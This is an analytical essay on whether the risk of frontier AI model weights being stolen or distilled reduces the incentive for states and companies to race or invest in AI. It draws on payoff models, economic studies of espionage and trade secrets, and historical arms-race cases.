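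Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much of AI progress comes from ideas and how much from compute. The post attributes about half of past progress to each. If so, a model that made algorithmic research four times as fast would only about double the overall rate of progress, because it would not produce more chips. A shortage of chips would limit a thief with a stolen research model sooner than it would limit the developer.

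### When a short lead matters

Continued training may keep a developer three or six months ahead of a thief. Whether this gives anyone a reason to invest or to race depends on what a lead of a few months is worth.

A few extra months of lead are worth very little if military advantage grows gradually. An army that needs ten years to make good use of an AI model gains little if the enemy's model is nine months older than its own rather than three. Theft makes little difference in this case, but only because the lead had little military value anyway. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect in some civilian uses. Once several models do a job about as well as anyone needs, being first to the next improvement brings little benefit.

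Short leads matter more when the two sides compete directly. Pilz and colleagues cite financial trading and lawsuits, in which the side with a slightly better model may take most of the winnings. Hacking is probably another example, since an attacker only needs to find a flaw the defender missed.

Models with similar scores on a general index can also differ greatly on particular tasks. Kimi K3 was about five points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch index. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It never reached the most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best models reached that stage for an average of 20 flaws. An intelligence service that needed this ability would not have had it if its model were five months behind.

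A short lead is valuable to defenders too. In June 2026, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. UK AISI describes the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, but the delay helps only if they use it. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. A thief with an old model can still do a lot of harm to people who are slow to update.

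Leads matter most if AI progress starts to compound. Suppose AI ability could be measured numerically. If it doubles every year, a side that is three months ahead has a system about 19 percent better. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the system eight times as good. This is why AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* calls a lag of just over six months "a lifetime in the AI world".

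Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that if the United States were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, it would have a strong incentive to use it immediately, and China would have a strong incentive to prevent that, perhaps by bombing American data centres. The post also says both sides might recognize the danger in advance and make a deal. This assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage within weeks or months, which nobody has been able to test.

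If a threshold of this kind exists, theft weakens the incentive to race only when the thief can put the stolen system to use quickly enough to defend itself. Suppose China steals the American system on the day it is finished and needs three months to put it to use. If the United States can disable China's weapons or AI projects within two months, China can't use the system in time, and winning is worth as much as it would have been with perfect security. If the same operation takes a year, China has the system running for the last nine months and can use it to defend itself.

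## Whether lower returns lead states to invest less

A state that expects a rival to copy its best AI model has less to gain from building it. It may keep spending as much anyway if stopping would not stop the rival. The prospect of theft can deter a state from starting a race but do little to make it leave one that is already under way.

### An illustration with theft in both directions

The earlier formula for the stake in a race assumed that both states had the same chance of stealing the winner's model, and that at least one of them would build one. The following example drops both assumptions. Its numbers are invented, and it ignores the cost of development for now.

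| Who has the model | Value to this state |
|---|---|
| Only this state | *W* = 10 |
| Nobody | *N* = 5 |
| Both states | *S* = 4 |
| Only the rival | *L* = −10 |

This state slightly prefers a world without the model to one in which both sides have it, perhaps because it worries about accidents or about what the rival would do with a copy. Let *t* be the chance that the rival steals this state's model while it is still worth stealing, and *u* the chance that this state steals the rival's. (Earlier, *u* stood for how much use a thief gets out of a copy. Here every successful theft gives the thief full use.)

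Winning the race is then worth (1 − *t*)*W* + *tS*, and losing it is worth (1 − *u*)*L* + *uS*. The stake is the difference between the two:

(1 − *t*)*W* + *tS* − (1 − *u*)*L* − *uS*.

If both states are equally good at stealing, *t* equals *u* and the formula reduces to the earlier one, (1 − *t*) × (*W* − *L*). The stake is 20 without theft and 4 if each side has an 80 percent chance of stealing the other's model. This is the case David Mathers had in mind when he suggested that better security might encourage racing.

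If the rival still has an 80 percent chance of stealing this state's model but this state has no chance of stealing the rival's, winning is worth 5.2 and losing is worth −10, so the stake is 15.2. The state keeps about three quarters of its motive to win, even though the rival will probably copy whatever it builds. If instead the state's own model is safe and it has an 80 percent chance of stealing the rival's, the stake is 8.8.

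A state's ability to steal therefore weakens its motive more than its exposure to theft does. Adding ten percentage points to *t* lowers the stake by 0.6, while adding ten to *u* lowers it by 1.4. This is because sharing the model is only somewhat worse than having it alone, but far better than facing a rival who has it alone. If a state thought sharing was nearly as bad as losing, its exposure to theft would matter more.

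There is some evidence that theft between states tends to be mutual. American University (2024) describes research by Akoto that found economic espionage is more common between countries with similar industries and technical abilities. Akoto's explanation is that countries benefit more from secrets they are equipped to use. But two states that can both steal may still have very different chances of success, and neither knows its own chances well. A cautious government might plan as if its rival's spies will succeed and its own will fail, in which case it would keep most of its motive to invest.

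### Starting a race and staying in one

If nobody is racing yet, the state has to compare winning with leaving things as they are. Starting pays only if

(1 − *t*)*W* + *tS* > *N*.

With the numbers above, starting is worthwhile only if 10 − 6*t* exceeds 5, which requires the chance of theft to be below five sixths, or about 83 percent. This calculation is for a rival that does not race. The next table adds the case in which both states race, with an even chance of winning and equal skill at stealing.

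| Chance of theft | This state races alone | Both race | The rival races alone | Nobody races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 1.6 | −4.4 | 5 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At theft rates up to 80 percent, the state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both states would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 90 percent, it becomes a stag hunt, in which the state does best to race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back. The two states can then avoid a race if each trusts the other to hold back.

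Once the rival is racing, however, theft reduces the benefit of joining in but eliminates it only when theft is certain. The benefit is 10 points without theft, 2 points at a theft rate of 80 percent and 1 point at 90 percent. Theft also makes a race less frightening, so a state that would otherwise avoid provoking its rival may worry less about doing so.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model in which the race can also be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable, meaning that neither state gains by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues do not model theft, but theft could shrink the winner's advantage.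 They also find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level. A theft that brings the follower level with the leader could therefore undo some of the calming effect of a smaller advantage.

Biological weapons may be a case of a state giving up a technology partly because others could copy it. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists consider and act on dangers* (1966) reports the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson's argument that chemical and biological weapons were not yet cheap but would be once somebody had done the pioneering work. Nuclear weapons would stay in the hands of large states because nobody could afford to make one in a workshop. A country that already had nuclear weapons therefore stood to gain little from pioneering cheap chemical and biological weapons, and could lose a good deal when others copied them. In the illustration's terms, *N* was high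 and *S* was low.

Three years later President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The ease of copying was at most one of several reasons, since the weapons were also unpredictable and the United States could deter its enemies without them. The Soviet Union continued its own programme in closed cities that most maps left out.

### Theft in the case against racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use theft in a similar way in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with a payoff table for the view they oppose, which is that a state should race because the winner can dominate everyone else. They then change the payoffs in three steps.

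| | Only this state races | Neither races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Theft is only one reason the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 in the third row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect a state that is falling behind to consider sabotaging or attacking its rival's project. And they think AI may improve so gradually that no single step lets the leader dominate a rival who is slightly behind. In that case, the leader would need a large lead to dominate, and theft makes such a lead hard to build.

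They conclude from the third row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is only no longer strictly dominant. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Racing is still weakly dominant, because it is never the worse choice and is sometimes the better one. A state with any doubt that its rival would hold back would therefore race.

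A state does better by holding back with its rival than by racing alone only in the last row, where the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 and the game becomes a stag hunt. So theft supports the argument, but the benefits of cooperation and deterrence are decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying much on the numbers beyond their order. But in the third row, the order depends on a small difference. Racing would be strictly dominant again if racing alone were worth slightly more than 3, and not even weakly dominant if it were worth slightly less.

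They also leave the last column at 0 throughout, although a state that doesn't race can steal the winner's model too. Raising that value to 1 would leave a state in the third row with no reason to race. This would probably go too far, because theft also makes losing less bad for a state that races. In the earlier illustration, an 80 percent chance of theft still leaves a fifth of the advantage of racing against a rival that also races.

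Whether states are deciding to start a race or to stay in one depends partly on whether a race has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers were still moving between countries, and many leading models had open weights. If they are right, theft could matter a lot, because a state deciding whether to start a race compares the result with a situation it already finds tolerable. But governments that believe a race has begun will act as if they are already in one.

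### How much to spend

Governments rarely choose between racing and doing nothing. They decide how much to spend, which calls for a slightly different calculation. Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined spending, and that one unit of spending costs one point. If this state spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, its chance of winning is

*x* / (*x* + *y*).

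Each state keeps spending until the last unit of money raises its expected return by only what that unit costs. When both have the same stake, each spends a quarter of it. They each spend 5 without theft, and 1 if each has an 80 percent chance of stealing the other's model. Expected theft lowers investment here, in line with the original argument. Both states are also better off, because they waste less on trying to outspend each other and the loser will probably get a copy.

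If only one state can steal, the victim has a stake of 15.2 and spends about 3.5, while the thief has a stake of 8.8 and spends about 2. Combined spending still falls, from 10 to about 5.6, but the state that expects to be robbed now invests more than the thief, because it would lose more by losing the race.

Different assumptions about how money produces results can change the answer. Stupak, in *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races*, finds that when competing companies can spy on each other, their total investment may rise or fall. Grabiszewski and Minor (2019), in *Economic Espionage*, find that stronger protection against foreign spies can raise or lower research spending at home, and can even lead to more stealing.

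Companies do seem to cut research spending after espionage. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026) found that research spending at companies hit by espionage fell by about 40 percent within five years. But their revenues fell by about as much, so they also had less money to spend. Governments, however, pay for weapons with tax revenue, which does not fall when a rival steals a weapon. The theft may even make it easier to persuade voters that the country has to spend more.

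### Waiting for somebody else to pay

If theft is certain, no state can end up as the only holder of the model. States then no longer fear losing the race, and they are tempted to free ride on each other's investment.

This can happen only if the states want the model to exist, which requires a different value of *N*. In the illustration so far, nobody having the model was worth 5 and both having it was worth 4, so neither state had reason to want the other to build it. Now suppose that nobody having the model is worth 0, both having it is still worth 4, and development costs 1.

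A state that pays for development gets 4 − 1 = 3 whatever the other does. A state that waits gets 4 if the other pays and 0 if it does not. One stable result is that one state always pays and the other always waits. If the two have no way of settling who pays, each may leave the other guessing. In the balanced outcome, each state abstains just often enough to make the other indifferent between paying and waiting. If *q* is the probability that a state abstains, this means that

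3 = 4 × (1 − *q*),

so *q* is one quarter. Both states abstain with a probability of 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. Both pay with a probability of 9/16. Even when theft is certain, they are nine times as likely to develop the same model twice as to leave it undeveloped.

Free riding becomes a bigger problem as development gets more expensive. If development costs 3 instead of 1, each state abstains with probability 3/4, and the chance that nobody develops the model rises to 9/16. If it costs more than 4, no state develops the model. The problem also grows with the number of states. With five states and a cost of 1, the chance that none of them develops the model is about 18 percent.

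This narrows Peter Jordan's claim that nobody has much incentive to pay for training in a world without security. The claim holds for a company that can earn nothing from a model once everyone has it, but not for a state whose benefit from using the model exceeds the full cost of training it. Such a state gains from training the model even if it resents that its rivals get it too.

Rivals also need to be very confident that theft will succeed before waiting makes sense. Suppose each side now has only an 80 percent chance of stealing the other's model, and a state left without the model while its rival has it again gets −10. If its rival is developing the model, a state can expect 1.2 from waiting and 2.2 from developing its own, after subtracting the cost of development. Waiting becomes the better choice only when the chance of theft exceeds 90 percent. Free riding is more tempting between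 allies, because a state that fails to get a copy of its ally's model has less to fear.

A thief also needs its victim to keep investing. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models a company trying to make a breakthrough while a competitor may be spying on it. If the company expects a lot of spying, it gives up its experiments sooner, which makes a breakthrough less likely and gives the competitor less reason to spy. If states behaved in the same way, heavy theft would partly undermine itself by leaving less to steal. But a state that feared its rival would be slower to give up than a company with a disappointing project.

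### When a small lead decides the race

So far, extra effort has improved a state's chances gradually. In some races a tiny lead settles the matter, and then even a modest stake can justify a lot of effort. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study this in a model of two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each state divides its effort between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would harm both. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by *k*, its chance of winning is

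1 / (1 + *e*^(−*mk*)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because neglecting safety increases a state's chance of winning by more.

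The return on extra effort is the stake multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. If theft cuts the stake from 20 to 4, but a particular effort now improves a state's chances five times as much, the state has as much reason to make that effort as before. States could therefore compete harder because the technology is getting closer, even as theft makes winning less valuable.

The Manhattan Project may have gone through such a change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. U.S. spending on the project rose to 0.4 percent of national income in 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to this growing certainty, although the United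 States had also entered the war in the meantime.

The same model can show why theft may have opposite effects at different stages of a race. It includes a measure of enmity, which is how much a state loses when its rival wins. A loser who can copy the winner's technology suffers less, so the prospect of theft works like a reduction in enmity. Take the extreme case in which the stronger performer always wins and both states know how far apart their research capabilities are. The leader's level of safety is then

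gap in capability / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1, at which there is no risk of disaster. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and accepts a 75 percent chance of disaster. If the prospect of theft halves enmity to 0.4, safety doubles to 0.5. But if the follower has also been stealing along the way and has halved the gap to 0.1, safety falls back to 0.25. The expectation of a theft after the race makes states compete less hard, while thefts during the race bring them closer together and make them compete harder.

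Spies also tell a government how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety when they learn they are close. On balance, this knowledge makes a race more dangerous only if small leads are highly decisive. In one of their calculations, it does so when *m*, which measures how decisive a lead is, rises above about 6.

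They cite the space race as an example of how a state reacts when it learns that it is close behind. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other was working on a satellite, but President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave the American programme a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he sped up the programme, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months.

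### Leads that the rival cannot see

A state might agree to go slowly and then race in secret. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this temptation in a model of two AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company can develop its models at full speed or hold back to the pace of safety research. A company that gets ahead of safety research exposes both companies to the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

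Each new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before its release. A company that breaks away can therefore race for that long before its competitor notices. If the hidden period lasts *H* months and safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the maximum speed of development, the lead grows to

(1 − *g*) × *H*.

If a company doing safety research advances at half the maximum speed and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is worth three months of development at full speed. The competitor can then start racing, but it never catches up because both companies have the same top speed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that long hidden periods make mutual restraint harder to sustain. If the danger is small, the companies race even when the hidden period is short. If the danger is very large, they can sustain restraint however long the period lasts. At intermediate levels of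 danger, restraint holds only if the hidden period is short enough.

Theft could change this result in favour of restraint. A rival with a spy inside the company would learn about the hidden model and might get a copy, which would erase much of the lead. A state that expected this would have less reason to break an agreement. But a government that wrongly believes its secret project is secure will still be tempted to cheat, and its rival may not protest, for fear of exposing its spy.

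### Motives that theft leaves intact

In the illustration, a state cares only about who has the model and judges the chance of theft correctly. Real governments also have motives that theft barely affects, and they can badly misjudge their rivals.

Fear is probably the most powerful of these motives. If a state thinks that a rival with sole possession of the model would destroy it, *L* might be −100 instead of −10. With an 80 percent chance of theft on each side, its stake is then 22, which is more than the calmer state's stake of 20 with no theft. Even a small chance of failing to steal the rival's model is enough to keep a frightened state investing.

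Britain's response to the French ironclads of the 1850s and 1860s shows how a state may react when it loses a lead. According to Fuller's *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, Britain was about to gain a decisive lead in wooden steam-powered battleships when France built the *Gloire*, a seagoing warship with iron armour. Britain responded by building the larger *Warrior*. When the French ordered more ironclads, the Admiralty warned that France might control the English Channel by the spring of 1862. It felt it had to respond to every new French ship, even though many taxpayers objected to the cost. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, dismissed a proposed treaty that would let Britain have twice as many ironclads as France, because he expected Napoleon III to laugh at it.

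Losing one expensive advantage thus led Britain to pay for another. The comparison with AI is limited, because France still had to build every ship, and Britain could hope to stay ahead by building more. A state whose models leak as fast as it trains them cannot hope to stay ahead in models, though it might spend more on chips instead.

A government's fear of a rival can also outlast the evidence for it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the mistaken estimates for the rapid American build-up, which reached more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. But the United States added nearly all of these after learning that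 it was ahead, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. Once a government has set up a large programme, it may keep paying for it after the original reason has gone.

A state may also want the prestige of being first. Theft can't take this away, just as Sputnik remained the first satellite after the Americans launched their own. A spy agency that copies a model in secret also can't claim credit for it. If being first is worth 3 extra points, the stake at an 80 percent chance of theft on each side rises by the full 3, from 4 to 7, because the prestige doesn't depend on who has the model afterwards.

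A state also keeps the benefits of using a model at home, for instance in hospitals and factories, after the model is stolen. In the illustration, starting a race was no longer worthwhile once the chance of theft exceeded 83 percent. If having the model brings more than 1 extra point in domestic benefits, starting is worthwhile even when theft is certain, as long as development costs less than the amount above 1 point. But a state that can steal its rival's model gets the same benefits from the copy, so they are a good reason to want the model but a weak reason to build it. When each side has an 80 percent chance of stealing, three extra points of domestic benefits raise the stake only from 4 to 4.6.

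A state that underestimates the risk of theft has no reason to invest less. If it believes that each side has a 10 percent chance of stealing the other's model, it acts as if the stake were 18. If the true chance is 80 percent, the stake is only 4, but the state will still budget as if it were 18. General Groves made a similar mistake about the Soviet bomb. Officials who want money for a project have a reason to tell their government that its secrets are safe.

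States can also overestimate how close a rival is to success, which gives them a reason to invest unrelated to theft. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research because he feared a German bomb. In 1947, in a remark that Emery-Xu and colleagues quote, he said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

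## Investment where copying was already easy

States fear one another, which is partly why they keep paying for technologies that rivals copy. Companies seldom invest for that reason. A company usually trains a model because it expects customers to pay more than the model costs, so premises 4 and 5 (developers invest for the sake of their lead, and expected theft therefore lowers investment) should fit companies better than states. Economists studied how copying affects research long before language models existed, and AI companies have recently had to decide how much to invest while competitors copied from them.

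### Why copying should discourage invention

The classic argument that easy copying discourages investment comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow argued that an invention is information, which costs very little to pass on, so once it exists, society gains most if everybody can use it for free. But then the inventor earns nothing, and a company that foresees this will not pay for the research. For example, if an invention costs 100 to develop and is worth 300 to society, but the inventor can collect only 80 before others copy it, nobody will develop it. Arrow concluded that companies in competitive markets spend too little on invention.

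He also noticed that information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. AI developers largely avoid this second problem because they can sell a model's answers while keeping its weights private, but they would lose that advantage if the weights were stolen.

### How companies protect what they invent

When economists asked companies how they protected the profits from their research, most relied on things other than patents. Arrow's argument suggests instead that companies would do little research without patents, which give an inventor a temporary legal monopoly. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey of 650 research managers in 130 American lines of business. The managers rated how well various methods protected the profits from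 new products and new production processes, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The last column of the table applies this list of methods to stolen model weights.

| Method | New products | New processes | What a theft of weights would do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 | Little: customers and sales staff stay with the developer |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | Shorten it |
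| Learning quickly from experience | 5.09 | 5.02 | Little: most of the experience is in people's heads |
| Patents that prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | Nothing, but a foreign spy agency can ignore them |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | End it, as far as the model itself is concerned |

Drugs were the only heavily surveyed industry in which most managers rated product patents above every other method.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on a similar survey of 1,478 research labs in 1994, by which time secrecy had become much more important. The labs said that secrecy and lead time had each protected just over half of their new products, more than any other method. The paper also compares larger companies in 33 industries across the two surveys. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in the earlier survey, but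 in 24 of them in the later one.

These surveys support premise 4, since companies in most industries rely on being ahead of competitors. They also suggest that companies have other ways to earn money from an invention, some of which would still work after a theft. But the managers were describing industries in which copying was slow and expensive. Levin and colleagues also asked what it would take to duplicate a competitor's major new product if no patent protected it. In 105 of 127 lines of business, the typical answer was that it would cost more than half of what the original had cost to develop, and in another four, that timely duplication was impossible. The usual estimate of the time required was one to three years. A thief with a model's weights avoids the cost of training and might have the model running in three months. The surveys don't show whether lead time would still protect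 a company whose competitors could copy that fast.

### When imitation helps the company that is copied

Semiconductors, computers and software all advanced quickly although patents protected them weakly and competitors copied one another's products. In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) think the copying may have helped. In these industries each invention builds on the one before, as Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet built on Lotus 1-2-3, which had built on VisiCalc. A competitor who copies an invention may have ideas for the next step that the inventor lacks, and the inventor can then build on those ideas.

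A simplified version of their model shows how a company can gain from being copied. Each advance earns $10 million, research costs nothing, and nobody can attempt the next advance until the previous one has been achieved. A company working alone has a 60 percent chance of achieving each further advance, and the series ends when it fails. Counting the advance it already has, it can expect 2.5 advances and $25 million. If a competitor copies every advance, takes half the revenue and tries independently for the next one with the same 60 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises to 84 percent, and the expected number of advances rises to 6.25. The original company's half of the revenue is then worth about $31 million.

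In this example the company gains from imitation as long as it keeps more than 40 percent of the revenue. Bessen and Maskin say explicitly that the result depends on some limit to how much revenue imitators take. If anyone could enter the market for free and copy instantly, imitators would drive the inventor's revenue to zero, and some form of protection would be essential. Bessen and Maskin assume that imitators first have to invest in specialised skills or equipment, or that copying takes time.

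They also cite a legal change that was close to an experiment. American courts made it much easier to patent software in the 1980s and 1990s, and the companies that acquired most of the new patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales, the opposite of what the usual argument for patents predicts.

AI research also builds on earlier work. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an article about the Chinese company Moonshot's model, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models, traces one technique from developer to developer. Researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a way of handling long texts more efficiently, in late 2024. Moonshot developed its own variant, Alibaba switched its Qwen models to a related design, and the American institute Ai2 used the original in one of its Olmo models. American companies can learn from methods that Chinese competitors publish, even if those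 competitors trained partly on American models' answers. They get no such benefit from an intelligence service that steals their weights and publishes nothing.

### East German industrial espionage

Espionage is usually hard for economists to measure, but East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of what its informants in the West delivered. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 items received between 1970 and 1989, with dates, code names and keywords.

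Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate how the spying affected total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They concluded that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

The 2017 working paper of the same title describes the method in more detail. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each item to one or more of 16 industries. They then checked whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more over the next three years in industries that had received more information, after accounting for research activity and the initial gap. According to ITIF (2022), an American think tank, the published estimate was that a one-standard-deviation increase in the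 flow of information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information traceable to the placement of informants already active in 1970, before the Stasi could have known how each industry would develop. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one, though the differences were within the margin of error. As a further check, they compared West Germany with 18 other countries that had received none of the information, and found that East German spying did not seem to close the gap between them.

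East Germany could probably have done without much of the material. Of the items the Stasi assessed, it rated only 2.8 percent "very valuable", and these accounted for much of the benefit. Espionage helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers could understand what they received.

The spying reduced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents afterwards, and the Stasi boasted of saving 75 million marks in research costs. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and did not think it could make a country a world leader. Electronics, the Stasi's main target, fits this description. The gap in electronics was wider in 1989 than in 1972, but the working paper estimates that it would have been much wider without the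 spying.

Keeping technology from a rival may lead the rival to do more research. In 2007 the United States restricted exports of certain technologies to China. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) cites a study which found that the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers responded by spending more on research and filing more patents in those technologies. Better security at American AI companies might therefore make Chinese developers invest more, even if it removed a cheap source of help.

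The effect on the victims matters more for premise 5. Glitz and Meyersson found no measurable effect on West German patenting or productivity. But the two economies traded in largely separate markets, so an East German factory that copied a West German machine took few customers from the machine's maker. Glitz and Meyersson expect that espionage could harm the victim's productivity if both countries sold to the same buyers. The West German authorities also caught few of the informants, so many companies probably never knew they were being copied and so could not have cut their research in response.

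Like the Stasi, a foreign intelligence service that ran a stolen AI model in secret would take no customers from the developer, and the developer might not find out about the theft. East Germany's experience is poor evidence of what happens when a competitor sells a copy openly.

### How protection changes research spending

When companies do find out, they may react strongly. The study of corporate espionage mentioned earlier found that victims' research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years, along with their revenue. Such evidence is scarce because, according to a UK government review, researchers have to measure something that companies are trying to keep secret.

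Economists can avoid part of this problem by studying the law instead of the thefts. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act gave companies clearer legal protection against the theft of their secrets, and American states adopted it at different times between 1979 and 1998. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, used these differences in timing to relate changes in protection to changes in research spending. The law was associated with 3.2 percent more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1 percent more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Makers of soap and of industrial machinery showed no significant change. Another study of the same law, *The Effectiveness of Secrecy As An Appropriation Mechanism*, found that companies also benefited more from the research they paid for.

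These effects point in the direction that premise 5 predicts, but they are small, partly because the law changed so little. Companies in states without the act still had locks, contracts and some legal protection, and the act did not guarantee secrecy where it applied. It would also do little to stop a foreign government. A developer that went from perfect secrecy to certain theft would face a much larger change, and no study has covered such a case.

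### The distillation campaigns

American AI companies lost some of their exclusivity in 2025 and 2026 without losing a frontier model's weights, as far as anyone knows. Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called Chinese companies' tactics for distilling American models "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" in their September 2026 warning.

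Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer might send. Stout also reports a more specific accusation from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He said on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand.

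The US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in November, after a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, and that American businesses already used those models widely because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as American ones.

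*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

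Lambert gives distillation even less weight, writing in Interconnects that it contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree" because Moonshot had clearly done the same difficult work on data, algorithms and training as its American competitors. Training on another model's answers also doesn't produce the kind of efficiency gain Moonshot reports. The company says that changes to the model's design and training made K3 about two and a half times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability.

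The dates also make it hard to attribute most of K3's ability to Fable. Fable 5 had been on general sale for about five weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3, so its answers could probably have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Earlier Claude models may have contributed more. Nobody outside Moonshot has its training records, and the people making the estimates have policy goals that may bias them. The committees want tougher measures against China, and Lambert wants open models to remain legal.

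How much distillation contributed to a rival's model matters less for the incentive to invest than for the political argument. A developer loses the same customers to a cheap rival whether the rival copied its model or built a similar one independently. Better security, however, could prevent only the losses caused by copying.

### Whether free models deter investment

Some Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so American companies soon have to compete with models that anyone can download. After the release of Kimi K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open-weight models "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure). As cloudmagazin (2026) explains the argument, open models spread AI to users about as well as closed ones, but they slow the development of better models because nobody will spend billions on the next training run if a free competitor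 quickly matches the result.

Ball works for a company that sells closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones. Lambert, who would not benefit, agrees about the direction of the effect. Strong open models reduce the profits that the leading companies can reinvest. They also lower what investors expect the companies to be worth in the long run, which makes it harder to raise money. Lambert thinks these effects will slow progress somewhat, but not enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

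Stout rejects Ball's argument that free substitutes threaten investment. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android phones and most of the cloud computing business on it. The money moved from the operating system to the products around it. Stout also argues that if customers still want to pay for the best model, free substitutes don't threaten investment, and if they don't, they have decided that the best model isn't worth its price.

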